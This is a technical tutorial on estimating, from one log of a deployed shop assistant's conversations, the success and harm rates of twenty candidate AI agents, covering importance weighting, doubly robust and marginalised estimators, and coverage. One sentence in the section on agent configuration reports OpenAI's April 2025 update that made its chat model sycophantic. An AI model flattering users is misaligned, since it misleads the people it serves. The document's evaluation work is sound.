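# Offline evaluation of many candidate AI agents from one shared log of deployment data

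## One log, many candidates: the problem and its terms

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision-making agent would perform, using only records of what a different agent did. Researchers developed it for fields such as medicine, education and online recommendation, where trying an untested decision rule on real people is expensive or risky. They have since applied it to agents built on large language models. Developers often have to assess several agents from one set of records.

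Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that answers customers, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. It has handled a million conversations, and the developer has kept a record of each one, including how it ended. The developer also has twenty candidates to replace it. Some are later checkpoints of the same language model (snapshots saved during training), some keep the model but change its written instructions, and one has a tool that the old assistant lacked. The developer wants to know how often each candidate would solve the customer's problem, and how often it would do a particular bad thing, such as paying a refund into the wrong account.

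Running all twenty candidates would answer both questions, but it is expensive. One pass of an agent over SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 software-repair tasks, cost between $715 and $935 in June 2026, depending on which of three frontier models the agent used (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *EarlyEval*). At those prices, running twenty candidates would cost between $14,300 and $18,700. The developer pays again after every change to a prompt or a tool, and a development cycle can include dozens of passes.

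Unlike live runs, test suites at least keep an agent's mistakes away from customers. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives irreversible side effects and the cost of model calls as reasons to avoid live runs. For example, a company may not be able to recover a refund that an agent has paid out. Testing in a simulator is not always possible either, because accurate simulators are hard to build when the environment includes patients, users or students, as Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

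### The agent is the whole configuration

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every situation. *OTROPE* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models from logged data, treats a language model as a policy that maps prompts and contexts to responses. An agent's policy depends on the model's weights and also on the system prompt, the tools, the sampling settings (such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is) and the scaffold, the program that passes text between the model and its tools.

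Changing the scaffold alone can change the results considerably. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of agents on many benchmarks, some models ran in both a specialised and a general-purpose scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 runs. The effects of separate changes also don't simply add up. When OpenAI reviewed an April 2025 update that had made its chat model sycophantic (too eager to please), its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. A new checkpoint with a new prompt is therefore a separate candidate, and the developer cannot work out its value by testing the checkpoint and the prompt separately.

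### What the log holds

An episode is one complete piece of work, here a conversation from the customer's first message to the end. In the simplest case, it contains a single decision. The agent receives a context (the customer's message and order history) and takes an action (refund or no refund), and the developer scores the outcome. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that stores, for each decision, the context x, the action a, the score r, and the probability p with which the agent chose that action.

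The agent that produced the log is the logging policy, written μ, and an agent under evaluation that did not produce it is a candidate, written π. The probability p is the propensity of the logged action, μ(a | x). Suppose the logging policy issued a refund in some context with propensity 0.2, and a candidate would do so with probability 0.6. That episode then has an importance weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, meaning it counts three times towards the candidate's estimate.

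Propensities are easy to lose. Agarwal and colleagues found that complex pipelines commonly log the final output, even when something overrode the algorithm's choice. On the news site MSN, for instance, editors sometimes locked a story in place, and typical systems recorded only the editors' decision. A filter that blocks some of an assistant's tool calls raises the same problem, so the developer has to either count the filter as part of the agent or log what the agent chose before the filter acted.

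A harder limitation is that the log records only the outcome of the action taken. If a conversation ended without a refund, the log doesn't show how the customer would have responded to one. Unlike a labelled photograph in supervised learning, which can be used to evaluate any classifier, a logged refund can be used directly to evaluate only agents that would have had some chance of issuing it.

The value of a policy, V(π), is the expected score of an episode when that policy acts. If the score is 1 for an episode that contains a defined harm and 0 for any other, the value is the harm rate. The value depends on the stream of contexts as well as on the agent. Agarwal and colleagues saw breaking news shift readers' interests across MSN, and they treat real applications as stable only for periods at a time. An estimate from last spring's conversations therefore applies to last spring's customers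 and may not hold for later ones.

### Episodes of many steps

Most agents act more than once before an episode ends. A Markov decision process is the standard model for this. At each step h the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. An episode of H steps then has probability

$$\Pr_\pi(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)=\nu(s_1)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\prod_{h=2}^{H}P(s_h\mid s_{h-1},a_{h-1})\,\pi(a_h\mid s_h),$$

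where ν is the distribution of starting states and P holds the environment's transition probabilities. Replacing the old assistant with a candidate changes the π factors and leaves ν and P alone, and this is why records of one agent can be informative about another at all.

For an agent that works in text, the natural state is the whole history so far. In the formulation of Liu, Xiong and colleagues, the agent chooses each action based on every page it has seen and every action it has taken. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, an action might be a search or a click on the buy button. Using the history as the state automatically satisfies the Markov condition, but it also means that hardly any state occurs twice in a log.

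The visitation distribution of a policy, written d, gives the probability that the policy is in state s at step h and takes action a there. Chen, Pacchiano and Paschalidis (2024), in *Multiple-policy Evaluation via Density Estimation*, use it to write the value as a sum over everything the agent might do:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h(s,a)\,d_h^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where r is the part of the score that falls due at that step. For a harm rate, r is 1 at the step where the harm first occurs and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the old assistant opens the payment screen in 40% of conversations and a candidate opens it in 80%, and that both, once there, pay the wrong account one time in a thousand. The two agents behave identically on that screen, yet their harm rates are 4 and 8 in 10,000. A comparison of their choices state by state would miss the difference, because it comes from how often each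 agent gets there.

### The task, stated exactly

Given K candidates, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ, the task is to produce K estimates such that

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{1\le k\le K}\big|\hat V_k-V(\pi_k)\big|\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

*Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (Dragazis, Chen and Pacchiano, 2026) uses this form, with the example of a clinician choosing among several pretrained models that recommend treatments. For the shop, K = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 would mean that if the developer repeated the exercise many times on fresh logs, then in at least 95% of repetitions all twenty estimates would be within one percentage point of the truth.

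The tolerance ε is absolute, so when harms are rare, ε has to be smaller than the harm rate in question to be useful. If every candidate has a true harm rate below one in a thousand, the developer can estimate zero for all of them and satisfy the guarantee at ε = 0.001 without using the log.

The developer also cannot choose the number of episodes in a finished log. Dann, Ghavamzadeh and Marinov (2023), in *Multiple-policy High-confidence Policy Evaluation*, distinguish minimising the data needed for a fixed accuracy from finding the narrowest intervals for a fixed amount of data. The shop's problem resembles the second, except that the developer also cannot choose which agent acts. Chen and colleagues point out that the achievable accuracy differs between candidates, depending on how much of what each would do appears in the log (its coverage). The log has no episodes in which any agent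 used the successor's new tool, and more conversations with the old assistant would not add any.

### Neighbouring problems

This task is easy to confuse with the reverse one, in which the logs come from several past agents and there is one candidate. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, by Kallus, Saito and Uehara, studies that case. It uses K for the number of loggers, each of which has a known or unknown policy and produces a data set of fixed size. For single-decision episodes, the lowest-variance estimator in a broad class of unbiased estimators ignores which logger produced which episode. It uses the average propensity over all loggers, weighted by the size of their data sets, together with a prediction of the expected score. For example, if 600,000 of the shop's conversations came from a version that would refund in some context with probability 0.1, and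 400,000 from one that would do so with probability 0.5, the pooled propensity is 0.26. The developer can therefore treat a log from several past assistants as if it came from one mixed logging policy μ. Adding loggers brings in more data and usually more variety, but adding candidates only increases the chance that some estimate from the same episodes will be misleading.

Live A/B testing gives each candidate a random share of real users and averages its scores on that share. OpenAI has described doing this with a small number of users once a model has passed its safety checks, tracking ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A/B testing needs no propensities and works however little a candidate resembles the old agent, but it uses a lot of live traffic. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, the shop would need about 33,000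 live conversations per candidate, or some 670,000 altogether, to reach ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 for all twenty. *Fast A/B/n Testing* (2026) presents a method that reduces this traffic by reusing one observed outcome for every policy that would have made the same decision.

Agarwal and colleagues claim that logs reduce the data needed by far more, citing a calculation in which evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests. Such a reduction requires the logging policy to give every relevant action some minimum probability. This is easy in one of their applications, where a controller waits between one and nine minutes before rebooting an unresponsive machine, but infeasible when the actions are all the paragraphs an assistant might write.

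A developer may only want to pick the best candidate. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) argues that in many applications choosing or ranking policies matters more than knowing their exact values. There is some evidence that rankings can also be predicted more reliably than scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found across eight benchmarks that predictions of agents' absolute scores degraded when the scaffold changed, while predictions of their order held up. However, those predictions used live runs on a subset of the tasks.

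In the worst case, selecting a policy from a log alone can need essentially as much data as evaluating one. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) prove this in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, where selection means returning a candidate within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof uses a selector to estimate a policy's value. The selector picks between that policy and a dummy policy of known value, and its pick indicates which is worth more. Repeating this with different dummy values narrows the estimate. Selection is sometimes much easier, most obviously when all the candidates are equally good and any pick is correct. But for harm rates a ranking is not enough, since the least harmful of twenty agents may still be too harmful to release.

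Training a new policy from the log is yet another problem, in which the algorithm searches a large class of policies for one with a high estimated value. The winner's score is therefore partly due to luck in that particular log, so Jiang and Xie evaluate the learned policy on episodes held out from the search. The shop needs the same precaution if any of its twenty candidates was trained on data from the million conversations.

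### A log in hand and a log made to order

The shop's log already exists, but much of the theory of evaluating many policies at once assumes that the evaluator will collect a log for the purpose. The word "offline" does not reliably show which assumption a paper makes. Dann and colleagues say explicitly that they gather new data, and *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (2025) calls its problem "online". Chen and colleagues, however, wrote in 2024 of an "offline sampling distribution", although their algorithm also collects new data. It runs policies in the environment to estimate roughly which states the candidates reach, computes a good mixture, and then draws fresh episodes from that mixture. The abstract of their 2025 conference version drops the word "offline".

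Dragazis and colleagues also collect new outcomes, but they distinguish querying a candidate from observing an outcome. Querying a candidate means finding out what it would do in a given context without carrying out the action. This takes little effort, whereas observing an outcome requires somebody to administer the treatment. The shop's developer can query all twenty successors on logged contexts as often as the budget for model calls allows, but the log doesn't contain the outcome of an action that nobody took. OpenAI relies on such queries in Deployment Simulation, a method it described in June 2026, which uses an unreleased model to regenerate responses in recent conversations.

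The episode counts in the published guarantees apply to a well-designed log, and collecting one means letting the candidates act on real users, which the developer was trying to avoid. A log from one deployed assistant may need far more episodes for the same accuracy. Its advantage over a designed log is that the policies under evaluation need not have been known when the data was collected, as Agarwal and colleagues observe, so evaluating a new candidate requires no new conversations.

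## How a logged episode is reweighted for another agent

Importance weights turn a log of one agent's episodes into an estimate of another agent's harm rate. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and recommender-system researchers often call it inverse propensity scoring.

In one kind of message to the shop, a customer asks for a refund. The assistant can reply without giving a refund, refund the card on file, or send the money to an account number that the customer has typed into the chat. The harm is money reaching the wrong account.

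| Action | Old assistant | A | B | C | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reply | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Card refund | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Typed-account refund | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **True harm rate** | 0.0059 | 0.0064 | 0.103 | 0.5 | |

The developer can find out how often each agent would take each action, but doesn't know the chances of harm or the harm rates in the bottom row.

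### The weighted average

The estimator multiplies each episode's score by its importance weight and averages over the n episodes in the log:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

To see why this is right on average, write q(x, a) for the average score after action a in context x, and take the expectation of one term:

$$\mathbb E_\mu[w\,r]=\sum_x\nu(x)\sum_a\mu(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a)=\sum_x\nu(x)\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a)=V(\pi).$$

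The propensity cancels and leaves the candidate's own value.

In 10,000 such conversations, the old assistant would on average send 9,000 plain replies and issue 900 card refunds and 100 typed-account refunds. Nine of the card refunds and 50 of the typed-account refunds would do harm. For B, a card refund has weight 0.30/0.09 = 3.33 and a typed-account refund has weight 0.20/0.01 = 20. The weighted harms add up to 9 × 3.33 + 50 × 20 = 1,030, or 0.103 per conversation, which is B's true harm rate. Reweighting the same 59 harms for the other two agents gives 0.0064 per conversation for A and 0.5 for C.

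The cancellation works only if the recorded propensity is correct. If the shop had recorded 0.02 for typed-account refunds instead of the true 0.01, B's estimate would converge to 0.053, and a larger log would not correct the error.

Reweighting also requires μ(a | x) to be above zero wherever π(a | x) is, a condition that Jiang and Xie describe as a form of coverage. If the old assistant had never refunded a typed-in account, no logged episode would contain the dangerous action. The calculation would never divide by zero, so no error would appear, and B's estimate would settle at 0.003, the harm from its card refunds alone. The developer could still notice that B's weights averaged 0.8, when they should average 1.

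### How much the log is worth to each candidate

An unbiased estimator is right on average over many logs, but the developer has only one. How far a single estimate is likely to stray depends on the variance of the weighted scores. For scores between 0 and 1, this variance is at most the second moment of the weights, which in a single context is

$$\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\mu(a)}.$$

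For B, the second moment is 0.28 + 1 + 4 = 5.28. Typed-account refunds make up 1% of the log and contribute 4 of the 5.28. The second moment is 1.03 for A and 100 for C. The largest weights are 1.56 for A, 20 for B and 100 for C. Jiang and Xie point out that the second moment cannot exceed the largest weight, because the weights average 1. They use this to prove an error bound that grows with the square root of the largest weight instead of the largest weight itself.

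Dividing n by the second moment gives the usual effective sample size: 97% of the log for A, 19% for B and 1% for C. In practice developers compute it from the observed weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i\bar w_i^{\,2}},\qquad \bar w_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

An appendix to *Assessing treatment efficacy for interval-censored endpoints using multistate semi-Markov models* (2025) derives this form from the variance of the weights.

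The formula is only a rule of thumb. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace it to Kong (1992) and argue that it rests on too many approximations to be even a reasonable estimate. The formula also ignores the scores, an objection that *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) takes from the statistician Owen. This matters a great deal for rare harms. B's largest weights fall on the action that most often does harm, so its weighted scores have a variance of about 2.0 per episode, against 0.092 for live episodes of B. The 10,000 logged conversations therefore give about as much precision as 460 live ones, which is 4.6% of the log rather than 19%. The figure is 0.5% for C and 89% for A.

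Owen's alternative multiplies each weight by the size of the score before applying the formula, so that only harmful episodes count. In the example, it comes to about 57 episodes for A, 53 for B and 50 for C. Reweighting can't raise it above 59, the number of harmful episodes in the log. Because the three values are close, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) is a similar share of the true harm rate for each candidate, at 13% to 14%. In absolute terms, it is 0.0008 for A, 0.014 for B and 0.071 for C.

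### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

Part of the error comes from luck in how often the old assistant happened to take the heavily weighted actions. The self-normalised estimator reduces this by dividing by the total weight instead of n:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the log contains 130 typed-account refunds instead of the expected 100, and half of them do harm. The ordinary estimate of C's harm rate is 65 × 100/10,000 = 0.65. The self-normalised estimate is 6,500/13,000 = 0.5, which is correct. Self-normalising also keeps the estimate within the range of the scores. In a log of only 100 conversations, with three typed-account refunds of which two did harm, the ordinary estimate would be an impossible 2.

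The drawback is some bias in small logs. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) describes the estimator as only asymptotically unbiased, meaning that the bias vanishes as the log grows. If the log has no typed-account refunds, the estimate for C is undefined because all the weights are zero.

The direct method instead fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the score of each action, then averages the predictions over the actions the candidate would take. It has low variance, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate. If the model put the chance of harm from a typed-account refund at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the direct estimate for B would be 0.083 instead of 0.103. In Jeunen's simulations, the direct method did best with small logs and candidates far from the logging policy, until bias became the larger part of its error at roughly a million samples.

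The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the weighted log to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

With the faulty model, the correction for B averages 0.01 × 20 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.02, which brings 0.083 back to 0.103. The method is called doubly robust because, when the developer also has to estimate the propensities, the estimate is still right in a large log if either the propensity model or the score model is right (Jiang and Li, 2015, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*). When the propensities are known, the benefit is lower variance, because the large weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole scores. To keep the estimate unbiased, the developer has to fit the score model on different episodes from those used for the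 correction. Jiang and Li split the log in two, fit a model on each half, correct it with the other half, and average the two estimates.

These are the standard errors for 10,000 conversations in the example:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | 0.0008 | 0.014 | 0.071 |
| Self-normalised | 0.0008 | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| Doubly robust, with exact predictions | 0.0007 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
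| Live episodes of the candidate | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Even exact predictions of the chance of harm leave most of B's and C's error in place. Half of typed-account refunds do harm, but the model can't predict which ones, and the weights of 20 or 100 still multiply that randomness. A bad model can also increase the error. If it put the chance of harm from a card refund at 0.3, A's standard error would rise from 0.0008 to 0.0015. Jeunen also warns that doubly robust estimation is not guaranteed to improve estimates in practice. He proposes combining several estimators according to how their errors vary together. On logged recommendations from a fashion retailer, the combined estimator's confidence interval was 47% as wide as that of the best single estimator, the doubly robust one.

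### Twenty steps instead of one

Now suppose the assistant faces the same choice 20 times in a conversation, independently each time, and the conversation counts as harmful if any of the 20 choices does harm. The old assistant's harm rate becomes 11%, A's 12% and B's 89%, and C is almost certain to do harm.

The weight of a whole episode is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the logging policy. The environment's probabilities are the same in both and cancel, leaving a product of action ratios:

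$$\rho_{1:H}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_h\mid s_h)}{\mu(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

Since the steps are independent, the second moment of the product is the product of the per-step second moments. For A it is 1.03 to the power of 20, or about 1.8, so the log's effective sample size is still more than half its actual size. For B it is 5.28 to the power of 20, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and for C it is 10⁴⁰.

The most likely mixture in a conversation with B is ten plain replies, six card refunds and four typed-account refunds, which occurs in 4.4% of B's conversations. The old assistant produces that mixture about once in 14 million conversations, so a log of a million probably has none. If one did appear and ended in harm, its weight of about 610,000 would by itself add 0.61 to the estimated harm rate. The estimate is even less reliable for C, because only a conversation made up entirely of typed-account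 refunds gets any weight. Every weight would almost certainly be zero, so the ordinary estimate would put the harm rate of C, the most dangerous of the three, at zero.

Xie, Ma and Wang (2019) explain in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* that the logarithm of the weight is a sum of one term per step, so its variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Exponentiating that sum to recover the weight makes the weight's variance grow exponentially with the number of steps. Self-normalising usually helps, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth.

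In Jiang and Xie's worst-case bound, the number of episodes needed grows with the largest one-step ratio raised to the power H. The bound stays manageable only if that ratio exceeds 1 by no more than about 1/H, so longer tasks require the candidate to be closer to the logging policy. Even A fails when the task is long enough. Over 200 steps its second moment is about 410, which makes the log only as informative as one less than a quarter of 1% of its size.

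#### Dropping the later ratios

A harm at step 5 can't depend on what the agent does at step 6. Per-step weighting therefore gives each score only the ratios up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{step}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\rho^{(i)}_{1:h}\,r^{(i)}_h.$$

The later ratios average 1, so omitting them introduces no bias. For B, the weight on a harm at step 5 now has a second moment of about 4,100 instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

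Weighting each step separately, instead of the whole episode, can raise the variance rather than lower it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a two-step example in which the variance is 0.2304 with whole-episode weights and 0.2688 with per-step weights. An episode's score is a sum over steps, and changing the weights also changes how the terms vary together, which can make the sum noisier.

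A harm rate avoids this problem if the score is 1 at the first harm and 0 at every other step. Each episode then has at most one non-zero term, so products of terms from different steps are always zero, and dropping the later ratios can only reduce the variance. For B, in a log of a million conversations, the standard error falls from about 17,000 to about 130, which is still too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1.

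#### A floor on the variance

The doubly robust estimator also extends to many steps. Jiang and Li apply the one-step correction repeatedly, working back from the end of the episode:

$$D_h=\hat v(s_h)+\rho_h\big(r_h+D_{h+1}-\hat q(s_h,a_h)\big),\qquad D_{H+1}=0.$$

Here ρ_h is the ratio at step h alone, q̂ predicts the total score from that step on, and v̂ averages q̂ over the candidate's choices. The estimate is the average of D₁ over the log.

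One test of doubly robust estimation used Mountain Car, a toy task in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Each episode had 100 steps, and the logging policy picked among three actions at random. With 5,000 episodes, doubly robust estimation beat the ordinary and self-normalised per-step estimators for all four candidates. In a sailing simulation, the self-normalised estimator did as well as doubly robust estimation for two of the four candidates.

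Mountain Car is a favourable case, because the car's movements are deterministic. Jiang and Li show that their estimator removes only the variance due to the agent's own choices, and customers are unpredictable too. They also prove that if every history counts as its own state and nothing more is known about the environment, no unbiased estimator can have a variance per episode below

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H}\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\rho_{1:h}^{2}\;\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_{h+1})\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_h,a_h\big)\Big],$$

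where V(s) is the candidate's expected score from state s and the empty product ρ₁:₀ is 1. The squared product of ratios appears in the bound itself, so a cleverer unbiased estimator can't get rid of it. For B the floor works out at about 7.9 × 10⁹. With a million conversations, the standard error would be at least 89 even with perfect predictions.

### Marginalised weights

Jiang and Xie give a simple example of this failure. There is one situation with two possible actions. The old agent picks between them at random, and the candidate always picks the same one. After 20 steps, only about one logged episode in a million matches the candidate throughout, and all the others get zero weight. Yet a few hundred logged steps would be enough to learn what each action does. Whole-episode weights miss this because they treat every sequence of choices as different, even when all the sequences pass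 through the same situation.

Marginalised weights use that repetition. They replace the product of action ratios with the ratio of visitation distributions at each step:

$$\hat V_{\text{marg}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s^{(i)}_h,a^{(i)}_h)}{d^{\mu}_h(s^{(i)}_h,a^{(i)}_h)}\,r^{(i)}_h.$$

The ratio is how much more often the candidate reaches the situation, multiplied by how much more often it then takes the action. In the earlier payment-screen example, the candidate opens the screen twice as often but behaves identically there, so every harm on that screen gets a weight of 2 × 1 = 2, which correctly doubles the estimated harm rate.

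Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that this ratio equals the average of the product weights over all the histories that could have led the old agent to the same state and action. Averaging removes differences between these histories that no longer affect the outcome.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives a version of the idea for tasks that never end and illustrates it with states arranged in a circle. The old agent moves clockwise with some probability, and the candidate moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Both visit every state equally often in the long run, so the correct weight is just the one-step action ratio, while the product weights have exponentially large variance.

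In the 20-step example, the state only has to record whether a harm has already happened. Conversations that reach step 20 without harm are 0.14 times as common with B as with the old assistant, so a typed-account refund at that point has a weight of 0.14 × 20 = 2.8. With a million logged conversations, the standard errors are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode weights | 0.0005 | 17,000 | 10¹⁷ |
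| Per-step weights | 0.0004 | 130 | 10¹⁴ |
| Marginalised weights, with exact ratios | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The bottom row assumes exact ratios, which are not available in practice. The developer can compute the action part of a ratio from the propensities, but has to estimate the state part from the log, because how often a candidate reaches a state also depends on the environment. Xie and colleagues estimate it one step at a time from weighted counts of logged transitions, while Liu, Tang and colleagues fit a function to a balance condition that the true ratio must satisfy. An error in the estimated ratio biases the result even when every propensity is exact. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds some protection by combining the ratio with a value model, so that the estimate is accurate if either one is.

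The improvement is real when the counts are good enough. In the bound of Xie and colleagues, the number of episodes needed grows at most with the cube of the number of steps, or only in proportion to the number of steps if the total score has a fixed limit, as a harm rate does. But the bound applies only if the old agent visited every relevant state often enough. For a log of a million conversations, that means at least about 220 expected visits to each state at each step.

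An assistant that works in text falls far short of this condition if its state is the whole conversation so far, because hardly any conversation occurs twice. The average of the product weights over a single history is just that history's product weight, so marginalising changes nothing. Xie and colleagues cite Jiang and Li's lower bound to conclude that no estimator can avoid exponential dependence on the number of steps when the states are whole histories.

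The developer can make states recur by summarising them, for instance by recording only that the payment screen is open. According to Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, this is safe if the score is independent of the product weight among episodes with the same summary. Suppose that 90% of the old assistant's visits to the payment screen follow an identity check, but only 50% of a candidate's do. If the wrong account gets paid once in 10,000 visits after a check and once in 100 without one, the logged rate is 1.1 wrong payments per 1,000 visits, while the candidate's would be about 5. Adding the identity check to the summary corrects this underestimate, but every added detail leaves fewer logged visits to each state.

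## Coverage: what it means and how far a log can measure it

Every estimator in the previous section gives some logged episodes more weight than others, so it needs good coverage, meaning that the log contains enough of what the candidate would do. A log can meet a weak definition of coverage without meeting a stronger one, and a developer who has only the log can't always tell which definitions it meets.

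### Three grades of coverage

Shared support, the weakest grade of coverage, requires the logging policy to have had some chance, however small, of doing everything the candidate might do. In terms of visitation distributions, d^μ must be above zero wherever d^π is. This makes a weighted estimate right on average but does not limit its variance.

The next grade requires the weights to have a finite second moment:

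$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)^2}{d^{\mu}_h(s,a)}<\infty .$$

Chen and colleagues write the log's distribution as μ, so in their notation this is the sum of d²/μ. The number of episodes in their guarantee grows in proportion to this sum. Some papers subtract 1 from the sum and call the result the chi-squared divergence. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) mentions this divergence as one of two measures of coverage.

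The strictest grade limits the largest ratio. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines a coefficient C^π as the smallest constant for which

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mu}(s,a)}\le C^{\pi}\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

A finite largest ratio implies a finite second moment, which in turn implies shared support. Neither implication works in reverse. Suppose that the payment system is down, so every attempt to issue a refund fails. After each failure the old assistant tries again with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives up. A candidate that retries with probability p makes exactly k attempts with probability (1 − p)p^(k−1), so its weights and their second moment are

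$$w(k)=2(1-p)(2p)^{k-1},\qquad \mathbb E_\mu[w^2]=2(1-p)^2\sum_{k\ge1}(2p^2)^{k-1}.$$

| Candidate | Shared support | Second moment | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with probability 0.4 | yes | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| Retries with probability 0.6 | yes | 1.14 | infinite |
| Retries with probability 0.8 | yes | infinite | infinite |
| Switches to a tool the old assistant lacked | no | infinite | infinite |

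The candidate that retries with probability 0.6 is easy to evaluate even though its ratios have no upper bound. Its weights grow slowly with the number of attempts (an episode with 20 attempts has a weight of only 26), and the old assistant rarely makes that many. The candidate that retries with probability 0.8 would go beyond 20 attempts in 1.2% of its episodes, but only about one logged episode in a million does. The estimate for this candidate still converges as the log grows, but if harm can happen after any number of attempts, the estimate has infinite variance and the usual standard errors don't apply.

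When an agent has finitely many actions and steps, there is a smallest positive propensity, so shared support guarantees the other two grades. What matters then is how large the largest ratio and the second moment are. Suppose a candidate takes an action 1% of the time, and the old assistant took it once in a million times. The largest ratio is 10,000 and the second moment is about 101. All three grades hold, but the usual formula gives a log of 100,000 episodes an effective sample size of only about 1,000.

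The size also depends on whether the developer compares whole conversations or the states reached at each step. In the 20-step example from the previous section, B's whole-conversation weights have a second moment of about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. If the state records only whether a harm has already happened, the second moment at step 20 is about 38. The log therefore provides reasonably good coverage of the situations B would reach, but almost no coverage of its complete conversations.

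### One candidate or every policy in a class

The coefficient C^π is defined for a single policy. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* contrasts it with a uniform coefficient, the largest C^π over all policies. In the refund example, policy C has the largest ratio of any policy over the three actions, 100, so the uniform coefficient is 100 even if the developer only wants to evaluate policy A.

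Covering every policy is demanding because it requires highly exploratory data that adequately covers every state and action, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Theorists mostly need this coverage for training, where an algorithm that searches a class for the policy with the highest estimate may choose one that the log barely covers and that scored well by luck. Cao and colleagues say that coverage of the whole class is typically needed when an algorithm has no protection against such overestimates. If the algorithm is suitably pessimistic about thinly covered behaviour, coverage of one good policy can be enough. *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this pessimistic approach and measures single-policy coverage by a version of the second moment.

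The shop's developer has a fixed list of twenty candidates, so the log has to cover only those twenty. Adding a poorly covered candidate to the list doesn't make the other estimates less precise.

Coverage alone may also be insufficient if the developer has to fit a model of the score. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, reports that no algorithm is guaranteed to learn from a manageable (polynomial) amount of data, even if the data covers every policy and the class of models contains every policy's true value function. The paper's table lists learning as possible if the data also comes from running a policy, as the shop's conversations do.

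Steier (2025) writes in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that reliable policy improvement is impossible without further assumptions when the coverage coefficient is infinite. The choice of coefficient matters, because the candidate that retries with probability 0.6 has an infinite largest ratio but a second moment of 1.14, which gives an effective sample size of 88% of the log. Steier also proposes a deployment gate in which a developer first estimates coverage and abstains if it is poor, but coverage is itself hard to estimate for an agent that acts over many steps.

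### The candidate's path depends on the world

In a single-decision task, the developer can calculate coverage without observing new outcomes, because both policies' probabilities are available for each logged context. Over many steps, coverage also depends on how customers and software respond to the candidate, and the log records those responses only where the old assistant took the same steps. When coverage is poor, the log therefore lacks some of the information needed to measure it.

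Suppose a candidate asks "Would you like the money sent to another account?" in 30% of conversations, and the old assistant never asked this. Most customers might say no, with no harm following, and the question would then add nothing to the candidate's harm rate. Or many might type in an account number, and one in ten of the conversations where the question is asked might end with a payment to the wrong account, which would add three percentage points. The log is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can distinguish them.

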